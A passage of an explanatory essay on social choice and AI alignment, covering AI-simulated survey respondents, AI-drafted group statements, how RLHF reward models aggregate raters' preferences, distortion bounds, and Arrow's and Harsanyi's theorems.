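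In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and experiments, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, the model Claude Opus 5.5 receives information about one participant and predicts that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

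| Method of prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic information | 60.4% |
| Model with answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

So knowing people's age, race, party and the like adds almost nothing here to knowing the most common answer, while an interview and a survey together close about two thirds of the remaining gap. A random fifth of the interview transcript, equivalent to about 24 minutes, gave 67.1 per cent.

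Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the consistency of people's own answers, which makes the results look better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports a score of 0.88 on this scale for Twin-2K-500, a set of survey answers from 2,058 Americans used to build "digital twins", or simulations of particular people. The same calculation gives 0.92 for the best simulations in the table, but also 0.75 for predicting that everyone gives the most common answer.

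Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, and 1,784 took part. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On a scale where 100 per cent means identical answers, the twins scored 74.8 per cent. A model given only demographics scored 74.6 per cent, a model given no information about the person scored 73.4, and random answers scored 62.9.

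The twins were somewhat better at predicting how people differ from one another. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with people's real answers (1 would be perfect and 0 useless), compared with 0.15 for predictions from demographics alone. This is still weak, and other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same for personality scores. In many set-ups, the predictions stayed close to what the model would predict for people in general, and GPT-4 was only a partial exception.

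The two large studies got different results partly because they tested different things. Views on religion or the family are fairly stable and connected to much else that a person says in an interview, while many of Peng and colleagues' tasks were new. The newer model may also have helped. But even in Park and colleagues' study, interview-based predictions of how people would divide real money in economic games were only as accurate as predicting the average choice for everyone.

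### What good averages can hide

Suppose 60 of 100 residents want a Sunday market and 40 don't. A model predicts 60 supporters and 40 opponents, but assigns these answers to residents at random. Its total is correct, but on average it is right about only 52 residents. Its predictions may be good enough for a single vote on the market, but they can't be used to work out which residents to compensate, or to combine residents' answers on several issues into packages that real people want.

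High individual accuracy can also hide errors about a small group. If 10 of the 100 residents use wheelchairs, a model that is right about 88 of the other 90 but only 2 of these 10 is still 90 per cent accurate. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with higher education and income and for political moderates. The twins' answers also varied less than people's own answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes, so unusual views tended to disappear.

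Richer information reduces this problem. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst predicted political groups was 7.9 percentage points when predictions used only demographics and 5.2 when they used interviews and surveys. The 5.2-point gap was no larger than the difference in how consistently those groups answered. The gap between education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often rose from 2.7 to 3.9.

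Errors that the models share are more likely to change the result of a vote than independent errors. Peng and colleagues' digital twins gave answers more favourable to the use of algorithms in hiring than the people they represented did. Suppose 55,000 of a city's 100,000 residents oppose letting an algorithm screen job applicants, and models predict how each resident would vote. If each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the models will predict about 54,000 votes against, and the proposal will still fail. If the models are right about every supporter but mistake 10,000 opponents for supporters, they will predict only 45,000 votes against, and the proposal will pass.

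| | Oppose | Support | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual residents | **55,000** | 45,000 | |
| Models with independent errors | **54,000** | 46,000 | 90% |
| Models with a shared lean | 45,000 | **55,000** | 90% |

Independent errors mostly cancel out, and with this many voters they have practically no chance of changing the result. The shared lean reverses the result, and would do so in a city of any size. Kahng and colleagues' guarantee for the Borda count doesn't apply here, because it assumes independence, and a common tendency in the underlying language model violates that assumption. Measuring individual accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, since both sets of models are 90 per cent accurate.

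Such leans are large enough to matter. Peng and colleagues found that, across the outcomes they studied, the twins' average answer was off by about a third of the typical spread in people's answers. They note that averaging the answers of about ten randomly chosen people would be roughly as accurate.

But predictions can still make a small survey more informative. Suppose the city asks 400 random residents how they would really vote and compares their answers with the predictions. With the shared lean, about 10 per cent of them will turn out to be opponents whom the models counted as supporters. Adding those 10 points to the predicted 45 per cent gives an estimate of 55 per cent opposition, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Without the models, the city would have to ask 1,100 people to be that precise. (This works only if the models already exist, since interviewing 100,000 people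 to save 700 survey responses would be absurd.)

### Drafting statements for a group to endorse

Language models can also write new options instead of relying on ones somebody else has written. This helps with open questions, such as what a country's abortion policy should be. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that turns many people's written opinions into a short list of statements that represents them proportionally.

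The method needs answers to two kinds of query. A discriminative query asks how well a given statement would capture a given person's view. A generative query asks for a new statement that a chosen number of people in a group would rate as highly as possible. Suppose 100 people are to get five statements, so that each statement represents 20 of them. The process works as follows:

1. A generative query finds the statement whose twentieth-highest rating in the group is as high as possible.
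2. Discriminative queries identify the 20 people who rate it highest, and the process assigns the statement to them.
3. Those 20 leave the group, and the process starts again with the remaining 80.

After five rounds everyone has a statement. This takes five generative queries, plus 300 discriminative queries if the process checks everyone still in the group each round.

If the answers to the queries are correct, the list satisfies balanced justified representation. This means there are no 20 people who would all rate some statement, written or unwritten, at or above a certain level, but who each received a statement they rate below that level. To see why, suppose there were 20 such people, and consider the first round in which one of them received a statement. All 20 were still in the group, so the generative query could have returned the statement they all rate at or above that level. The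 statement it returned must therefore have had a twentieth-highest rating at least that high. Everyone who received it, including the member of the 20, rated it at or above that level, which contradicts the assumption.

Fish and colleagues collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 Americans, produced five statements, and showed them to 100 others. Of the second group, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one said it captured their view less than well.

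Real language models make errors when answering the queries. A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves a weaker guarantee that declines gradually as the errors grow. The sequel also limits the total length of the list. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, nine tenths of the text should go to the majority, whereas a looser condition would allow one statement of equal length for each side. The guarantee requires the error to be limited for every participant. If the model badly misreads a small group, the list can appear to represent that group without doing so.

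In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) propose that chatbots consult simulations of people whenever a user asks a contentious question. A chatbot might keep simulations of 1,000 randomly chosen people and consult ten of them, selected to represent the range of views on that question. The researchers prove that the number of simulations needs to grow only with the logarithm of the population. But their guarantee weakens as the simulations diverge from the people they represent, and their experiments tested how well the ten represented the other simulations, not real people.

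The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, looks for one statement that a whole group can accept. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the system then predicts how each participant would rank the drafts and chooses one through a simulated election. Participants criticize the winning draft, and the system can revise it.

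*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes the main experiment, which involved 5,734 UK residents in 2023. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them higher for clarity and fairness. Participants' views also moved closer together. The preference for the machine's statements was modest, at just over 56 per cent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

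Critics object more to the aim of optimizing for agreement than to the results. Volpe argues that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards consensus, and that optimizing for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. Palomo Hernández points out that anyone who chooses what to optimize is already assuming a view of what deliberation is for. A statement can also win wide endorsement by being vague, for example "the town should treat every neighbourhood fairly".

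Prediction errors do less damage in the Habermas Machine than in a virtual vote because participants read the resulting statement. If the system predicts a participant's views wrongly, she can say so, and the group can reject the statement. In the city's virtual vote on hiring algorithms, the 10,000 opponents whom the models miscounted would never have found out.

### Does a predicted vote have the authority of a real one?

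Even if a bank can predict with near certainty that you would accept a loan on certain terms, you don't owe it anything until you sign. Many people think voting is similar. A vote gives information about what someone wants, but it also helps authorize a decision, which a prediction can't do for her. Lee and colleagues note that Western democracies often base the legitimacy of their governments on the consent of the governed, which they seek through elections. If this is right, the objection to replacing votes with predictions would apply even if the predictions were perfect.

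A related objection is that asking people can change what they want. One volunteer in the food project had sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones. When she had to write a rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter. A model trained only on her first answers would have preserved an inconsistency that she rejected as soon as she noticed it. A model could instead try to predict what she would conclude after reflection (her extrapolated preference), but there may be no answer from her to check that prediction against.

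One reply is that people can authorize a model, just as they can give someone a proxy vote. The food project came fairly close, since many participants inspected their models and chose which should vote for them. They generally regarded the resulting algorithm as fair. The reply is much weaker for the Moral Machine. Its creators built the website to study how people judge accidents, so visitors who answered a few dilemmas hadn't agreed to help decide whom a car should hit. The reply also doesn't cover people who never took part. The food project, for example, left out the clients who eat the donated food and relied on staff at the recipient organizations to speak for them.

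Defenders also reply that the realistic alternative is often no consultation at all. Participants in the food project made 40 to 50 comparisons in an hour. At that rate, answering one question about each of 100 donations a day would take each participant at least two hours. *Habermolt* (2026) makes a similar case for letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, so human attention limits how many can take part.

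This second reply supports using predictions where nobody would otherwise be asked, but it doesn't justify replacing a vote that people could hold. It also matters who makes the final decision. Nearly all the participants in the food project were glad that a dispatcher would choose from the algorithm's list, partly because a person might know things missing from the models, such as which organization makes peach pies.

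People could keep more control by checking some of their models' votes and overruling those they disagree with. Checking the votes on five donations a day would take each participant about seven minutes. Over a few weeks, that would be enough for her to notice if her model often predicted her votes incorrectly, but each day the other 95 votes would still count without her seeing them.

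## What do current methods of training AI on human judgments aggregate?

The food-donation system kept a separate model of each participant until it counted their votes. Developers of language models usually merge people's judgments much earlier. Their standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading labs use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026).

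Raters first see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer pools all the comparisons and fits one reward model, a program that gives every answer a score r, on the assumption that

P(x preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(z))))

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

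This is the same formula as in the discussion of noisy rankings, except that one set of rewards has to explain everyone's choices, instead of each voter having their own utilities. The fit therefore treats disagreement between raters as noise. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result in *Distortion of AI Alignment* as the utility function of a "mythical" user. Merging judgments this way amounts to choosing an aggregation rule. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that designers make this choice even when they mean to stay neutral.

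### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

Suppose 100 raters judge three answers to a prompt. Sixty rank them A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, so A wins under pairwise majority voting. But B wins the Borda count with 140 points to A's 120 and C's 40.

If every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so the reward model also ranks B highest.

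| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

Although the predictions are wrong for every pair, each answer's predicted shares sum to its Borda score. A's two shares are 42 and 78, which sum to 120, and B's are 58 and 82, which sum to 140.

This happens because slightly raising an answer's reward improves the fit if the answer wins more often than predicted, and worsens it if the answer wins less often. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins therefore equal its actual wins, which are its Borda points. An answer with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the rewards and the Borda points give the same order. Ernst Zermelo derived the equation setting predicted wins equal to actual wins in 1929, while working out how to score tournaments.

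*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions for this result. The result applies to a single prompt and assumes enough comparisons for the developer to know the exact share of raters who prefer each answer to each other answer. The reward model must be able to give each answer any score, regardless of the other answers' scores. The developer must draw both answers in each pair independently from the same pool. The raters' choices don't have to follow the formula.

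The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable. Nobody ranks B last, whereas forty raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that the method can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

The result also depends on which answers are in the pool. If C were missing, A would beat B by 60 to 40 and get the higher reward. Adding C changes the result even though every rater places it directly below B, as they might if C were a clumsier wording of B. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of versions in the pool can affect the rewards.

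In 2025, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. A computer can estimate the weights by scattering random points over the space of possible answers and counting how many are nearest to each candidate. This takes little computation, but somebody has to define how close two answers are. The guarantee also requires raters to be almost evenly split between near-copies. In the example, everyone prefers B to C, so the guarantee does not apply. Weights of 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C would reduce the predicted share who prefer B to A only from 58 to 53 per cent.

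Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. In an idealized case, it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(k × r), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The weaker the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the higher k is. Suppose the starting model gives answers A, B and C equally often. After training, it gives B 51 per cent of the time if k is 1 and 95 per cent if k is 10, although most raters prefer A.

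### How far this describes deployed systems

Halpern and colleagues report that in many prominent deployments, developers ask several raters about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's verdict. The fit then follows Copeland's method instead of the Borda count, because each answer's score depends on how many others it beats. In the example, A would win, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning can decide which answer the model learns to give.

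Real reward models also can't score every answer independently. They have to score answers that no rater has seen, so they use the same parameters for all answers. As a result, they can violate unanimity, the requirement that an answer everyone prefers to another gets the higher reward.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen even with a single rater. To put numbers on its example, suppose a reward model scores answers by a weighted sum of detail and politeness, whose squared weights must add up to 1. The rater gives detail a weight of 0.1 and politeness a weight of 1.

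| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The rater prefers X to Z and Z to Y. But X differs from both other answers by about one unit of detail, so the fit puts nearly all the weight on detail and gives Z a lower reward than Y. With several raters, the weights can be limited even if no one imposes a limit, because large weights increase the loss when raters disagree.

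A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily respect unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a simple neural network of fixed width with limits on its parameters. They found that better data can help. If the differences between the compared answers point evenly in all directions and are equally large, a linear reward model respects unanimity under some further assumptions, though it can still contradict the majority. The extra work is mostly in collecting or reweighting comparisons, and real data would only approximate these conditions.

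Unanimity can matter even though thousands of raters almost never all agree, because some developers have a model compare answers according to a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. Each principle can then be treated as a voter, and it would be strange if an answer that is worse than another by every principle got a higher reward.

There is much less evidence about deployed systems than these theorems might suggest. Developers are known to fit a single reward model to pooled comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe "preference collapse", in which training concentrates a model's output on a few highly rewarded answers and amplifies majority views. But the Borda theorem describes an ideal limit, and the failures of unanimity come from constructed examples, so neither result establishes which rule a particular company's chatbot follows or how often it ranks a unanimously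 preferred answer too low.

### How much welfare can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues measured the distortion of RLHF in the same model of noisy comparisons that Alipour and Goyal use, where a higher β means people more reliably pick what they prefer.

Even the best possible method loses some welfare in this model. Suppose β is 5 and there are a thousand possible answers. A fifth of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other users value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When A is compared with another answer, the first group almost always picks A and the second picks it 38 per cent of the time, so A wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers are also even. If each user makes only one comparison, the data look like coin tosses, and no method can find A, even though its average utility is 0.2, 2.5 times the 0.08 of every other answer.

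A second comparison from each user could reveal A. If users compare A with two other answers, about 31 per cent pick A both times. If they instead compare any other answer with two answers besides A, 25 per cent pick it both times. RLHF loses this information because it pools the comparisons without tracking who made them. Halpern and colleagues report several results showing that two comparisons per person, or a choice among three answers, can identify the whole range of preferences under suitable assumptions. Developers could then also maximize the Nash product, which they can't do with only one comparison per person.

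The unavoidable loss in the model is

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Without a penalty for drifting, Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this, or about 6.4. (For the ordinary Borda count, Alipour and Goyal's bound of about 5.1 is tighter.) When β is large, the distortion of RLHF can be at least about β, twice the unavoidable loss.

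With a limit on drifting, the loss can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10, and 999 users in 1,000 value answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The remaining user values B at 1 and the others at 0. C wins nearly all its comparisons, but because of that one user, B beats C about 10 times in 10,000, while A beats C only about 6 times. If C appears in the comparisons thousands of times as often as A or B, these rare wins decide the order of A and B, and B gets a higher reward than A.

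This would do no harm if the trained model could choose C. But suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and C so rarely that training can't make C common within the limit. The model then learns to give B, which has an average utility of 0.001, when it could have learned to give A, which has an average utility of 0.1, or 100 times as much.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. The two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab, and their theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The earlier paper sets no limit on how much the answers that raters compare can differ from those the starting model tends to give. The later one limits this mismatch and assumes that the developer clips extreme rewards. For a typical range of penalties for drifting from the starting model, the distortion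 is then roughly β × B, where B bounds the logarithm of how many times more or less common an answer is in the comparisons than in the starting model's output.

B grows only with the logarithm of the mismatch, so a thousandfold mismatch gives a B of about 7 and a millionfold mismatch about 14. The example with C needs a far larger mismatch than either. With no mismatch, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for the best possible method. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

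A developer can keep the mismatch small by having raters compare answers from the model about to be trained. Reusing old comparisons of another model's answers could make it much larger. Neither paper measured the mismatch or the loss of welfare in a deployed chatbot, so the favourable verdict also applies only to a theoretical model of training.

The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking visitors to compare the models' answers. It fits one score per model to the pooled votes. In the worst case, the top model could be about β times less useful to the average visitor than another model on the list. Gölz and colleagues also showed that some ways of choosing which models to pair make this gap unbounded. This concerns them because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

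### Learning from a game

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game instead of giving each answer a single score. Two players each pick an answer, and the player whose answer more raters prefer wins points equal to the difference in votes. The trained model plays the strategy that does best against its strongest opponent.

When one answer beats all the others, as A does in the example with 100 raters, the best strategy always picks it. When the majorities form a cycle, the best strategy is a lottery, called a maximal lottery in social choice theory. For the seven voters from the discussion of the Kemeny rule, A beats B by 3 votes, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. The maximal lottery picks A and C with probability 3/7 each and B with probability 1/7. Against an opponent who always picks A, for example, the lottery picks C and wins by 1 vote three times in seven, and picks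 B and loses by 3 votes one time in seven, so the two players break even on average.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning never loses more than the unavoidable factor in their model, however the pairs are chosen and whatever the starting model is. The proof for β = 5 fits in a few lines. If a user values answer x at u and answer z at v, both between 0 and 1, then

P(x preferred to z) − P(z preferred to x) ≤ 2.5 × u − 0.987 × v

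The strategy that Nash learning finds at least breaks even, on average, against every strategy within the limit on drifting, including the one with the highest welfare. Averaging the inequality over all users and answers therefore gives

0 ≤ 2.5 × (welfare from Nash learning) − 0.987 × (highest possible welfare)

So the highest possible welfare is at most 2.5 / 0.987, or about 2.53, times what Nash learning achieves.

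The method takes more computation than RLHF. Scoring a thousand answers takes a thousand rewards, but comparing every pair of them takes 499,500 comparisons. Given the results for all pairs, linear programming finds the lottery quickly, because the lottery is an equilibrium of a two-player game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Open-ended text has no complete list of answers, so developers train the model against answers from its own earlier versions, which only approaches the equilibrium. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the outcome, but near-copies can.

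### Different answers for different groups

Averages over the whole population can hide large losses for some groups. A developer could train a separate model for each group, but people belong to several groups at once. With 20 overlapping groups, there can be more than a million combinations of memberships, and most would have too few raters to learn from.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, found a method that needs much less computation. It stores one lottery over answers and one weight for each group. A user gets a mixture of the lotteries of the groups they belong to, and each new comparison updates what is stored for all of those groups. The computation per comparison is proportional to the number of groups times the number of answers. The number of raters needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups,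 but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. With enough comparisons, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and to measure welfare. For whichever of six overlapping groups did worst, the average distortion was 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 with coffees picked at random, without training. Training on the whole population raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups.

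A second test gave similar results, 1.07 against 1.36, but its ratings came from a language model playing 16 invented characters. Both tests had only a handful of options, so they provide little evidence about chatbots that write open-ended answers.

Other methods estimate each user's own reward function. Fitting a full model for every user would take too much data, so these methods adjust a shared model using a few numbers that describe each one. Halpern and colleagues warn that this personalization could reinforce what people already believe. Personalization also doesn't help when a single decision applies to everyone, such as who receives a donated kidney.

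### Turning welfare into a linear problem

Linear social choice makes such decisions easier by assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. One rule that Ge and colleagues propose under this assumption shortlists the option that is strongest in each feature, then picks the shortlisted option that the most people rank first. With ten features, the shortlist has at most ten options, however many there were originally. Ge and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for finding the option with the smallest worst-case loss for a particular set of votes. They assume complete and accurate rankings, whereas Gölz and colleagues assume noisy comparisons, so the two papers' bounds aren't directly comparable.

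Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply the same assumption to a whole series of decisions. Welfare is a complicated function of a model's parameters, which makes it hard to maximize directly. They instead describe the model by its impact, which is the average, over all the decisions it will face, of

(features of the first option − features of the second) × (probability of choosing the first − 1/2)

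A person's welfare, compared with deciding by coin toss, is simply the weighted sum of the impact's components, using that person's own weights.

Suppose Ruth and Ines share a chatbot that faces two kinds of question equally often. In the first kind, one answer is one unit warmer but one unit less precise than the other. In the second kind, one answer is two units more precise and equally warm. Ruth gives warmth a weight of 3 and precision a weight of 1, while Ines gives them weights of 1 and 2. Both want the more precise answer to the second kind of question, but for the first kind, Ruth wants the warmer answer and Ines wants the more precise one.

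| Answer to the first kind of question | Impact (warmth, precision) | Ruth | Ines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the warmer | (0.25, 0.25) | 1 | 0.75 | **1.75** |
| Warmer 70% of the time | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Always the more precise | (−0.25, 0.75) | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The possible impacts form a convex set, meaning any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Maximizing welfare is therefore a linear problem, and it stays linear if the developer adds a limit on harm. For example, if Ines must get at least 0.9, the best solution is the middle row.

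A model that chooses by the usual formula cannot reach the exact optimum, because its probabilities never reach 0 or 1. It can get close by multiplying the average of everyone's weights by a large number. In the example, a factor of about 11 guarantees at least 99 per cent of the best welfare. If the average preference between the two answers to the first kind of question were a hundred times weaker, the same guarantee would require a factor of about 1,060. Practical limits on parameter size can therefore rule out a near-exact solution when people are almost evenly divided.

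Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate their method with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and accidents. But their theorems assume the weights are known and don't address how to estimate them from noisy comparisons. The weights must also be on a common scale, like the utilities in the example of the empty plot.

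## Which difficulties would remain with unlimited computing power?

With unlimited speed and memory, NP-hardness would no longer matter. A computer could find the Kemeny ranking of a thousand options by scoring every order, and the town's best set of projects by checking all billion possible sets. But some of the properties we want from an aggregation rule contradict each other, so no rule can have them all, however much computation it uses. More computation also wouldn't answer questions about values, such as whose preferences count.

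### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking could meet five conditions. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, they are:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible profile of rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
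- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of x and y depends only on how each individual ranks x against y.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people. Pairwise majority voting fails only the second condition, transitivity, because majority preferences can form a cycle. The Borda count fails only the last, independence of irrelevant alternatives.

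The proof shows that the other four conditions create a dictator. Suppose Ruth and Tomas always get their way when they agree against Ines, and the three neighbours have these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Playground | Garden | Workshop |
| Tomas | Garden | Workshop | Playground |
| Ines | Workshop | Playground | Garden |

Ruth and Tomas both prefer the garden to the workshop, so the collective ranking places the garden above the workshop. If it also places the garden above the playground, Tomas has prevailed over Ruth and Ines, who both prefer the playground to the garden. Otherwise, the playground ranks at least as high as the garden and therefore above the workshop. In that case Ruth has prevailed over Tomas and Ines, who both prefer the workshop to the playground.

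Suppose it was Tomas. By independence, the collective ranking puts the garden above the playground whenever he prefers the garden and the other two prefer the playground. Suppose he ranks the garden first, the playground second and the workshop third, while Ruth and Ines both put the playground first. The collective ranking then has the garden above the playground because of Tomas, and the playground above the workshop because everyone agrees. The garden must therefore be above the workshop, whichever of those two Ruth and Ines prefer. So Tomas decides that pair as well, and similar steps show that he decides every pair.

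The same argument works for larger groups. If a group always gets its way, we can split it in two, and one of the parts will always get its way alone. The whole population gets its way when it is unanimous, so we can start there and keep splitting until one person is left.

The theorem covers every possible profile, but real preferences may be more orderly. Suppose people are choosing the height of a fence, and each likes a height less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majorities never form a cycle and the median voter's favourite wins. Many sets of options, such as a playground, a garden and a workshop, don't lie along a single line.

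For rankings in general, the usual response is to relax independence, which still leaves many rules to choose from. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives an example with 23 voters.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant-runoff voting, C is eliminated and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. B wins under ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle. A laptop can compute all three results instantly, but the computation doesn't determine which one to accept.

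### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, and collecting richer information avoids the impossibility only if that information can be compared between people. Suppose people grade each option from "terrible" to "excellent", and the rule orders options by their median grade. This rule meets the equivalents of all five conditions, but it relies on people meaning the same thing by "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a close relative of Arrow's result returns if their standards can differ widely. Amartya Sen found in 1970 that utilities, which measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, don't remove the impossibility either unless we can compare those strengths between people.

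If we do use utilities, a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 greatly narrows the choice of formula. It assumes that each person has consistent preferences over gambles, of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern described, and so does the aggregator. It also assumes that the aggregator prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and that there is at least one pair on which everyone agrees. The aggregator must then maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities:

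w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Other formulas can lead to choices that everyone opposes. Suppose an aggregator scores each outcome by the utility of whoever is worst off. It can give Ruth and Tomas 4 units of utility each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Both prefer the coin toss, because each expects 5 units from it. But either result of the toss leaves one of them with nothing, so the aggregator scores the toss at zero and gives them 4 each.

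In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Alex Mennen used this theorem to argue that an AI serving humanity should add up people's utilities. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better.) Mennen warned that adding a separate term for equality could lead the AI to make a choice that humanity unanimously rejects.

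One commenter objected that the assumption about consistent gambles excludes a common idea of fairness. For example, one agent might want to fill the universe with paperclips and another with staples, and each might have a 30 per cent chance of winning if they fight. An AI that tossed a coin between them would give each a 50 per cent chance, while an AI that chose a side would leave the other agent worse off than fighting. But no weighted sum can rate the coin toss above both of its possible results, because the toss's value is halfway between theirs. One reply was that the agents could toss the coin first and then build an AI that serves the winner. This would give them the fair gamble, although the resulting AI would give no weight to fairness.

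Even if we accept all of Harsanyi's assumptions, they don't determine the weights. The table shows the weighted sums for the empty plot when Ruth and Tomas each have a weight of 1 and only Ines's weight changes.

| Ines's weight | Playground | Garden | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **12.5** | 12 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 12.7 | **12.8** | 12.5 |
| 1 | 13 | 14 | **17** |

Any of the three projects can win, depending on the weights. Halving Ines's weight has the same effect as measuring her utilities in units twice as large. Harsanyi's assumptions even allow a weight of 1 for Ruth and 0 for everyone else, which would make her a dictator.

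Choices between gambles can't settle the weights, partly because they depend on a person's attitude to risk as well as the strength of their desires. Sen raised this objection, and Pivato (2010) illustrates it in *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* with two people, Juan and Sue, who get the same satisfaction from every outcome. Juan enjoys the thrill of gambling, while Sue gets anxiety attacks from it, so their choices produce different utility functions. Pivato suggests imagining that each has a delegate who wants the same things but is neutral about risk.

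Harsanyi also proposed a more direct comparison, in which people say whether they would rather be, for example, Ruth with a playground or Ines with a workshop. But people may disagree about this too, and someone must then aggregate their answers. *Aggregating extended preferences* finds that this creates a new problem related to Arrow's theorem, and recommends rules that violate independence.

A rough comparison is sometimes enough. The workshop has the highest total whenever Ines's weight is above 8/11, or about 0.73. Someone who is confident that the right weight is between 0.8 and 2 can therefore choose the workshop without being more precise, but someone who can say only that it is between 0.5 and 1 can't rule out any of the three projects. Pivato's model likewise ranks one option above another only if the first is better under every acceptable set of weights.

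### Is there a natural unit in the brain?

Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2011) suggested in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that neuroscience had made Arrow's theorem less worrying for an AI that aggregates human preferences. On his account, the brain encodes the strength of preferences as well as their order, in a natural unit, nerve signals per second.

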